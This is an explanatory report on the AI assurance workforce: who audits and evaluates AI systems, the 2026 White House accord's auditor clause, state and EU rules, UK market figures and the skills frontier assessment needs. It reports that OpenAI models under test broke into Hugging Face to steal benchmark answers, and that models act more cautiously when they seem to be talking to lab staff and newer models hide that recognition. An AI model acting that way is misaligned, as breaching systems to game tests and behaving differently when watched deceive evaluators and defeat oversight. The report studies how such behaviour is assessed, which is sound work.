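# The AI assurance workforce: who assesses AI systems for others, and what expertise they bring

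## What is AI assurance, and who is asking for it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system or the company that develops it. It exists because most people and organizations that depend on AI systems cannot examine them. A parent cannot inspect the chatbot on a child's phone, and a bank that buys a credit-scoring model rarely sees how the vendor trained it, so both rely on someone else to examine the system and report the findings. The assessor may be an accountant, a certification body, a software tester or a non-profit research group, and each trade has its own words for what it does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from a Washington advocacy group, rightly treats outside assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification as closely related practices,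 but anyone who relies on the result needs to know which of them took place.

### One chatbot, five kinds of check

Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot and tells parents that it is safe for teenagers.

An evaluation tests what a model does, or can be made to do. For example, a tester might write 4,000 messages of the sort a fourteen-year-old could send, some about algebra and some about crash diets or self-harm, and count the replies that a child psychologist would call harmful. If the count is twelve, someone still has to judge whether that is too many. The test also doesn't show whether the messages resemble what teenagers actually type, which is harder to establish. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and also difficult to foresee how people will use or misuse a system.

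An auditor compares a system or organisation with stated criteria and concludes whether it meets them. The criteria might come from a company's own child-safety policy, which requires staff to retest its chatbot after every update. The auditor might pick thirty updates from the log, ask for the test report on each and receive twenty-six. Evaluation results can be part of the evidence, but the conclusion is about whether the company followed its policy, so a company with a weak policy can pass.

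Attestation is more formal. Management makes a written claim, for instance that its age checks worked as described from January to June. An independent practitioner, usually an accountant, then gives an opinion on that claim. The SOC 2 report, which many software vendors show to their customers, works this way for controls over security and related matters. The opinion covers only what management claimed, so an opinion on age checks would not cover any diet advice the system gives.

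In certification, an outside body states that a person, an organisation or a product meets a standard. It matters which of the three holds the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so the chatbot company could hold that certificate even if the certifier had never tested the chatbot's replies to teenagers. In accreditation, an authorised body examines the certifier or testing laboratory and finds it competent and impartial, without dealing with the chatbot itself.

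Checks also differ in who does them. If the chatbot company runs the 4,000 messages itself, that is a first-party check. A school district that tries out the chatbot before buying it makes a second-party check, from outside the company but with a customer's stake in the result. A third-party assessor is separate from both. Any of the three can do evaluations and audits, but attestation and certification by definition require an outsider. The Center for Democracy and Technology says outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that an internal review lacks. These benefits aren't guaranteed, because the company may still choose and pay a third-party assessor and decide what the assessor may see.

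### A large market and a very small one

Most assurance work concerns ordinary business AI, such as tools that sort job applicants, models that score borrowers and agents that answer customers. The harms are mostly familiar. A hiring tool may turn away older applicants, or a customer agent may promise a refund that the company does not owe. An assessor can often compare the output with a known right answer or with settled law. The work has many clients and many kinds of supplier. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, is one of many companies that evaluate AI for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out how often a model writes software with security holes, or how much its answers shift with the wording of a prompt.

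The other market concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. An assessor may have to judge whether a model could help someone mount a biological attack, or whether it might act against its developer's intentions, and questions like these have no answer key. There are also very few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, counted roughly five frontier labs and questioned whether it makes sense to build a private assessment industry from scratch for so few, since government assessors might be faster and more independent. But the framework relied on mandatory testing before release by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, and let developers release their models if CAISI ran out of time, so the strength of the check would depend on CAISI's staffing.

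An assessor's record in one of the two markets is weak evidence of its competence in the other. A firm that has written hundreds of sound reports on customer-service agents may not be able to draw out a frontier model's full ability in a test. Similarly, a laboratory that is good at measuring biological risk may know nothing about employment law.

### Customers, insurers and the labs themselves

Business demand for AI assurance comes largely from buyers. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that an executive choosing between AI vendors needs to know who assessed the product, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Vendors that have the answers can give them to a customer's purchasing department. Laws in some places add to the demand. New York City, for example, bars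 employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

Insurers are interested in the same questions because they pay when an assessment turns out to be wrong. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. The package includes technical tests of the agent, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing is sensible because an agent may change between annual visits.

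Demand for assurance of frontier AI models comes from a different source, doubts about leaving safety checks to developers. An incident in the summer of 2026 gave grounds for those doubts. While being tested, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, and that OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were the cause.

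The incident added to calls from inside the labs for slower development, which would create an unusual need for assurance. No company can credibly slow down alone, because it risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party to verify that everyone has slowed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea went back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had in mind a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September to place outside evaluators inside the labs. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk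 teams, and the right to publish. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of this kind involves.

The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and "need to come to a consensus on what they want". Some officials also thought the existing safety-testing groups were too close to the leading labs. So there was already disagreement over who the trusted outsiders would be when the administration and the companies met.

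### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Later government statements list xAI as SpaceX. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

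The accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company first sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team then makes sure that those controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether they work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. In the terms used above, only the external auditor or evaluator provides a third-party check.

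That auditor is asked only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. As with the homework chatbot's weak policy, a lab with modest controls that work could receive an honest favourable report. The text also accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so one company could keep its commitment by hiring accountants to examine its procedures, and another by hiring researchers to attack its model.

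Even those in the room differed in their opinions of the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, although it acknowledges that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

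Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

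The task force has set deadlines for the six companies, but none for when the auditors must finish, as Stan points out, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so unless a company already has adequate standards, its auditor will start work with only a roadmap to assess it against. The auditor's job has also changed. September's text asked for an assessment of whether controls work, but the December statement, in the Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". For the homework chatbot, that would be the difference between checking the update log once and reading the conversations every week. The Reuters report doesn't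 name an auditor for any of the six companies.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord's sharpest critics have been professional auditors. Desai objected on 6 November that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her example is an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests what falls within it and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped to design the controls, its objectivity is in doubt. Customers may also think the report shows more than it does if the serious risks lay outside its scope.

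Her company sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it business. Three days later Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits to technology companies, made a similar plea (Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026)). He was open about the commercial side, arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. These commercial interests don't make the objection wrong. The auditor clause that webindia123 reports uses the word "independent" but includes no test of independence. Two weeks before the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has no audits to sell, had already raised a broader version of the worry. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the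 most consequential risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Neither the administration nor the signatories seem to have answered the two auditors directly. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said at the launch that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord has the signatories meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. This suggests that the companies will work out what a proper audit is as they go, which would let the parties under audit define what an auditor is. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*), but a definition written by the audited companies would do little to build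 that confidence.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has gone further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, and it sets access, retention and publication requirements. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the audit supports the Act's other duties. A developer must publish a framework, updated annually, that covers how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, secures its systems and governs itself. It must also issue a transparency report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model. An Illinois auditor can therefore compare the company's conduct with a public document, which the accord does not guarantee. California and Virginia have begun work on registers or licences for auditors.

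The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that contributed to the wording of the Illinois bill, likens the new auditors to the accountancy firms that approve large companies' accounts and risk their reputations in doing so. It cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts. The comparison is useful but a little generous, because Andersen's collapse came too late to help Enron's shareholders, though it may have frightened other auditors. Financial auditors also work from accounting rules that took decades to settle, whereas the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even on what the key risks of AI are.

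The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the code's safety chapter asks signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's drafters evidently thought that a willing company might be unable to find a qualified evaluator.

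## Who does the work, and how many of them are there?

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord is due to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. The accord's wording would allow them to choose an accountancy firm, a certification body, a product-testing company, a security start-up or a research non-profit. Few such organisations have examined a frontier model closely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

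### Accountants, certifiers and product testers

The best-known firms in AI assurance are the big accountancies. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit the accounts of most large listed companies, and they sell AI work to the same boards. Five weeks after the accord was signed, EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which advised directors to oversee AI more actively. Megan Duggan, a co-author, is a partner in EY's risk consulting practice, and EY also has a technology-risk practice on the assurance side of the firm. A single firm can therefore sell both advice on AI controls and assurance opinions on them, though independence rules limit what it may sell to the same client. Most people who do this work trained as accountants, IT auditors or risk managers.

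Consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini each have hundreds of thousands of employees, most of them in software and IT services. Booz Allen does similar work for government and defence clients. These firms both build and check AI systems, and the sales team that a customer approaches for an assessment may also want to sell it the system.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is best known for certifying management systems, but it also tests products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a BSI service in which testers assess a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended, and follow an international standard when they measure bias. A customer who hears that BSI has "checked" a vendor's AI should ask which service the vendor bought.

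Schellman and A-LIGN, the two American firms whose executives criticised the accord's auditor clause, earn most of their income from SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates for software companies. AI assessment is a natural addition for them because it involves the same clients and much of the same evidence. Their assessors tend to come from IT audit and information security.

UL Solutions, a listed company with a background in product safety, tests and certifies products for manufacturers. Its parent organisation, Underwriters Laboratories, began testing electrical goods in the 1890s. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories as evidence that companies will voluntarily pay for testing if buyers avoid untested products. One of their co-authors, Ryan Tovcimak, works at UL Solutions, so the company is at least interested in frontier audits, though this doesn't show that it has done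 one.

Public laboratories and defence contractors do similar testing for the state. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 15 officials and suppliers in 2025, reports that the contractor QinetiQ runs testing at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. British police asked the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, for independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition. The laboratory subcontracted a private company, so the organisation named on a test report isn't always the one that did the testing.

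### Algorithm auditors and professional attackers

Some much smaller firms specialise in auditing algorithms. BABL AI, an American company, is one of the better known, and it also sells courses to people who want to become auditors. New York City's law on hiring tools gave these firms a clear product, the yearly bias audit.

In Britain, larger assurance providers seem to examine AI systems more closely than smaller ones do. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed providers and found services ranging from light advice to checks of a system's whole life, from design to use. According to DSIT, Britain's technology department, larger providers tended to offer the full check with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones more often offered hands-off audits of governance. Cost may explain the difference, since a governance audit needs documents and interviews but no engineers.

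Individual academics also do this work, which shows how loosely the occupation is defined. Krywko spoke to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, and to Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle who directs a consultancy called Pangloss.

Security vendors get the owner's permission to attack a system as a criminal might, then report what worked. Irregular, a venture-backed company whose staff come largely from cybersecurity, has done this for OpenAI and Anthropic. Banks and software companies buy similar tests for the products they build on the labs' models, so red-teaming firms are among the few suppliers that can work in both the frontier market and the market for ordinary AI products.

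### The frontier specialists

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the most influential outside evaluator of frontier models. Beth Barnes founded it as a non-profit after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and it works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's visit to METR's Berkeley office. Barnes's team told Business Insider that governments, companies and even religious groups had asked them for help understanding what AI can do.

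Transluce, another non-profit, tests models and builds methods for studying how they behave. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads it. SecureBio, also a non-profit, recruits biologists to test whether models can help with dangerous biology. Apollo Research concentrates on models that deceive or scheme against their developers. It sells a monitoring product called Watcher as well as evaluations.

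On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called all four good choices but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

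Embedding evaluators inside a lab takes far more of their time than testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for doing it anyway. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks can arise months earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo says the Hugging Face intrusion arose this way and that no test of the final version could have caught it. To catch such problems, evaluators have to be present during development.

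If METR placed a team of five in each of the six accord companies, it would have five people left for everything else. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the field's own association, asks every frontier company to embed several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep technical expertise. Just over 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it. The field is small and close-knit, and Curi reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk.

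Governments have their own specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, and the American CAISI both test frontier models before release. They answer to ministers and agency heads, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing, under public oversight, partly because they think most governments will find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists.

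### Taking the British count apart

The best count of AI assurance providers is British, and it covers a much wider group than these specialists. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK and together employed 12,572 people. It put their gross value added, which is the value of what they produced less the cost of what they bought in to produce it, at £1.01 billion. This is smaller than their sales, but ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) mistakenly reported it to English accountants as revenue.

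DSIT divided the firms into four kinds.

| Kind of firm | Number | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |
| Total | 524 | 100% |

Only about one firm in six specialises in assurance. Most of these 84 firms are small, but together they account for £0.36 billion of the value added, more than a third. The largest group is companies that develop AI themselves. DSIT attributes this to developers being able to see how their models work when outsiders often can't. That is reasonable, but a developer that checks its own system is not a third party. A year later, the government conceded in its roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market.

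DSIT also uses the word "assurance" broadly. It found two main kinds of product. One is advice, training and help with setting up procedures, and the other is technical tools for assessing systems. A consultant who teaches a retailer to write an AI policy therefore counts towards the 524, as does an engineer who tests the retailer's model, although the consultant hasn't assessed anything. The number of independent assessors in Britain is likely to be well below 12,572.

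The firms have an average of 24 AI assurance staff each, but the distribution is very uneven. According to DSIT, the specialised companies and the AI developers employ 96% of the workforce, which works out at about 39 people per firm across 309 firms. The remaining 215 firms share about 500 people, or two or three each. These "diversified firms" probably include the accountancies and large consultancies. If so, either the best-known companies had hardly any AI assurance staff in Britain in 2024, or many of their people did this work as part of another job and the count missed them. In both cases, a big firm's total headcount is no guide to how many people it could put on an AI audit.

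We do not know how the 524 firms were identified, but earlier work by Frontier Economics, the consultancy whose annex supplied DSIT's economic figures, suggests how it might have been done. For *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier Economics worked with the company glass.ai to crawl the web for the descriptions that over 2 million British businesses gave of their own services. If the AI count worked in a similar way, a firm could be included by describing itself as a provider, whether or not it had any customers. Self-description is a sensible way to find firms in a field that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called fragmented and largely ad hoc, but it reveals little about what they can do.

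The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two different figures for the number of assurance firms. Its introduction says that the government's November 2024 analysis identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", while the minister's foreword puts the number at over 524. The roadmap does not explain the difference. Most likely, the 524 are all the firms that supply the British market, many of which may have their headquarters abroad, and the 161 are only those based in the UK. If so, the 84 specialised companies, which DSIT describes as UK-based, make up just over half of the domestic industry. This is an inference, however, and the difference between the two figures should not be read as growth or decline.

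The same caution applies to the claim of rapid growth. DSIT compares its 84 specialised companies with the 17 that a government study of the AI sector found in 2023, and concludes that this part of the market has grown significantly. It probably has, but the fivefold rise in two years could also reflect a more thorough search, since the second study was designed to find assurance companies and the first was a general survey of AI.

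### How many of them work on frontier models?

Very few people seem to specialize in evaluating frontier AI systems. METR has 35 employees, equal to less than 0.3% of DSIT's total for the British AI assurance workforce. METR is not included in that total because it is American and because DSIT left out non-profits and academic institutes. If there were ten specialist organizations in the world, each as large as METR, they would employ 350 people, or about 3% of the British total. Even if that guess is too low by a factor of three, they would employ only about 1,000 people.

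So the British figures are nearly useless as evidence that there are enough people to audit frontier labs, and METR's size is no better as evidence that a British bank will struggle to find someone to check its credit model.

In British defence, public-sector interviewees made the opposite complaint to Karner and colleagues, saying that assurance providers were too focused on frontier AI when buyers needed someone to check a wider range of systems. Because much of their work is secret, police forces couldn't describe their needs to the whole market, and kept going back to the same handful of vetted companies. Buyers in Britain can therefore face a shortage of suppliers even though the country has 524 of them.

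### Two forecasts for 2035

British ministers have given two forecasts for the value of the AI assurance market in 2035, £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. Both start from a 2024 value of £1.01 billion but use different assumptions.

For the lower figure, Frontier Economics assumed in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remained. It would then reach £6.53 billion by 2035, which implies growth of roughly 18% a year. When the technology secretary introduced the figure, he wrote that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". A hurried reader would think that reaching £6.53 billion depends on government action, but Frontier Economics expected the market to get there without much of it.

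The higher forecast appeared in September 2025 and assumes that Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI in general. Wider use would mean more AI to check, so the assurance market would grow by about 30% a year. The UK government's roadmap gives the figure without explaining how it was derived. It is also unclear whether £18.8 billion is a minimum or a maximum, because the roadmap puts the market at "over" that sum, while the ministerial statement of the same day, carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), puts it at "as much as" that.

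Neither forecast covers who would do the work. If value added per worker stayed at its 2024 level of about £80,000, then £6.53 billion would require around 81,000 people and £18.8 billion around 234,000. Automation would presumably reduce those numbers, perhaps by a lot. But providers were already reporting trouble finding staff when there were 12,500 workers.

### Why it is hard to hire

Complaints about a shortage of people are older than the accord. In March 2024 NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported in *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* that commenters thought there weren't enough people to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic told the agency that "red teaming talent currently resides within private AI labs". The International Association of Privacy Professionals described a substantial gap between the demand for experts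 in responsible AI and the number of people ready to do the work. Both had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic employs such people and the association sells training and certificates. They were also describing different shortages, because Anthropic meant people who can break a model and the association meant people who can help an organisation manage its AI responsibly.

British providers told the government much the same. Smaller firms in particular said they struggled to attract and keep staff. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, helps explain why. Firms were training AI auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and taught little that an auditor could use. People can come in from internal audit, cybersecurity, data science, software engineering or privacy law, and courses in each field cover part of the job,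 but the researchers found no clear route for someone who sets out to become an AI auditor. A small firm that spends a year training an auditor may then lose them to a larger competitor.

In defence, the skills shortage reinforces itself. Karner and colleagues found that government bodies turned to outside assessors because they lacked the skills to test AI themselves, and that the outside assessors were short of the same skills. Britain's intelligence agencies avoided this problem by building their own assurance teams before there was much of a market to buy from, and they still do most of the work in-house.

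Money alone does not seem to solve the shortage of people to assess frontier models. METR was advertising posts at up to $503,000 a year in August 2026 and still could not hire enough people, 金融界 reported. Barnes said that METR could raise the funds it wanted and would ideally be many times larger, but couldn't find the people. The two markets for assurance are also separate labour markets. In Britain, by contrast, the average AI assurance worker produced about £80,000 of value in 2024, or a little over $100,000, and the average pay in a profitable firm must be lower than that.

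METR competes for staff mainly with the labs, which want to hire the same people. The labs can offer shares, which a non-profit doesn't have, as well as more computing power and earlier access to new models. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role for which it has no counterpart. If he is right, auditors have to hire from the profession they audit, and every rise in pay at the labs raises the auditors' costs too. Many evaluators, including Barnes, used to work at a lab, which gives them expertise but also a conflict of interest.

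A Massachusetts bill would give independent verifiers access to models before release and the power to question AI companies, but there are not enough qualified people to staff such a system. Irwin (2026) reported in November, in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, that even advocates of outside auditing were alarmed by the shortage. Training more people may take longer than many supporters of such a system realise.

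### Where more assessors might come from

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting auditors from universities. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the technical skills, often need the money, and could learn audit methods through short courses. Universities look like the quickest source of technically able people, but not all of them would be impartial, because many machine-learning students hope to be hired by the labs they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues also propose teams drawn from several organisations. For example, a large firm might run the audit and bring in specialists in bioweapons or cybersecurity. This would use scarce experts more efficiently, but there is a risk that nobody would feel responsible for the conclusion.

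The other candidate is the consulting industry. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) found 403 consultancies that offered machine-learning services and had about 3.27 million employees in all. They ran keyword filters and language models over LinkedIn profiles and estimated that 1,121 of those employees, or about one in 2,900, were capable of technical machine-learning research. About half of the 1,121 worked at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees. The researchers found none at 126 of the firms.

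The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 252 to 3,165. In tests, the classifier behind it correctly rejected 92.6% of unqualified people, but at that rate it would wrongly accept about 240,000 when applied to three million profiles, more than 200 times the final estimate. The researchers correct for such errors statistically, but the result depends heavily on how rare they assume qualified people to be. When they tried the method on Anthropic, it put the number of research staff at 9 out of 2,000. They admit that this is implausible and blame missing data and assumptions tuned to consultancies.

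Their practical trial is more convincing, though small. They approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the list of 403, and eight did a three-day task: building a method that makes a model forget selected material in stages and fitting it into existing evaluation code. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. The companies' rates ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two did the trial for free. The researchers also gave the task to two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which failed on every attempt. Those models date from the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the work AI could take over now.

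So some people outside the labs can do hard technical work on AI safety, at prices well within a lab's budget. But the trial only tested whether they could carry out a task that somebody else had designed. Even the highly competent consultancies told Schons and colleagues that they would prefer an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve and take responsibility for its direction. METR can't find senior alignment researchers at half a million dollars a year.

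## What must an assessor of a frontier model be able to do, and who can do it?

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, but assessing one also involves work that ordinary auditors already do, such as sampling records and interviewing staff. The effect of the shortage of specialists depends on how much of the work requires them.

### From a threat to a test

An assessor starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to do harm, how they would do it and where the model would help them. A criminal gang and a teenager attacking the same hospital network need different kinds of help, so the assessor has to test for each differently. Building a threat model takes knowledge of the harm more than of AI. Someone who has investigated real intrusions knows which steps intruders usually fail at, and there is little point in testing whether a model can help with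 a step that nobody finds hard.

The assessor then has to design a test that gives a meaningful result. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for three qualities. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate under the test conditions, and external validity if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. It is reproducible if other people can run it again and get a consistent result. The code's suggestions for internal validity, which would be familiar to any experimental psychologist, include using a large enough sample, keeping the questions out of the model's training data and checking whether human graders agree with one another.

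If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no harmful reply, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would allow up to about 100,000 harmful replies a day. The calculation also assumes ordinary users, so it does not cover someone who spends a week looking for a wording that produces a harmful reply.

External validity is harder still, because a model may respond differently to different people. Researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer users who appeared to be from AI labs more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that newer models' reasoning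 no longer shows this. An assessor who gets access through a lab may therefore see more cautious behaviour than the public does.

Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, requires machine-learning engineers. A model that fails a test at first may pass once someone gives it more computing time, better tools or some extra training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the result looks the same as an accurate one. But a test that gives the model a national laboratory's resources shows little about what an amateur could do with it. The EU code calls for elicitation to match the abilities of likely misusers, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

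Assessors often test a model with its safeguards off to find out what it can do. Someone must then attack the safeguards to find out how much of that ability they keep from users. Penetration testers are well suited to this because they do similar work for security vendors. Brundage and colleagues value these testers' habit of hunting for unexpected failures and chaining small weaknesses together, which can reveal problems that a checklist would miss.

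Finally, an expert in the subject has to decide whether the model's answers are useful, wrong or merely alarming. This is easier for cyberattacks than for biology. A security engineer can run the model's code against a practice network and see whether it works. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so biological assessments depend more on opinion.

### From the test to a conclusion

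Much of the remaining work is examining the company. An assessor reads training and monitoring records to learn what went into the model, which tests it failed and which alerts staff acted on. One purpose is to check that the tested model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues point out that relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool can make an earlier result out of date, even if the underlying model stays the same. Companies also keep research versions, previews for partners and variants for particular customers, so an auditor who examines only the best-behaved version can mislead readers about the company even if the findings about that version are correct.

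An assessor also interviews staff, because records may not show why something was done. An employee can explain in five minutes why a test disappeared from the schedule, which an outsider might never work out from the files. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He exaggerates, since documents let an auditor check what people say. The assessor has to be good at getting employees to talk, even when they are loyal to the company and perhaps nervous.

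Testing internal controls is the most familiar task. An assessor might sample ten model releases and check whether each received the required safety approval beforehand. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that testing a model gives the most direct view of its dangerous capabilities, while auditing systems and governance gives broader and more durable coverage because risk increasingly depends on how the organisation controls its models. If that is right, ordinary audit skills will become more useful for assessing frontier models. However, the paper is a proposal for internal auditors and does not test how outside auditors perform.

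The assessor must then weigh this evidence, some of which will conflict, and write a conclusion that other people can rely on. Suppose a team tests a model for three weeks through the interface that customers use, and finds no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A sound report includes the length of the test, the limited access and the word "reliably". If the report omits these details, a hurried reader will conclude that the model can't help with cyberattacks.

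### Can a novice get help with a biological weapon?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes two ways a developer can argue that the risk of misuse is low. The developer can show that the model lacks the ability to help with misuse, or that safeguards prevent people from getting that help. A developer that claims its safeguards stop a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon is making the second argument and has in effect given up the first.

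*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives grounds for taking the danger seriously. It reports that novices with access to language models often reached expert level or better on computer-based biology tasks, and that the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. The tasks involved no laboratory work, so the result does not show that a novice could build a weapon.

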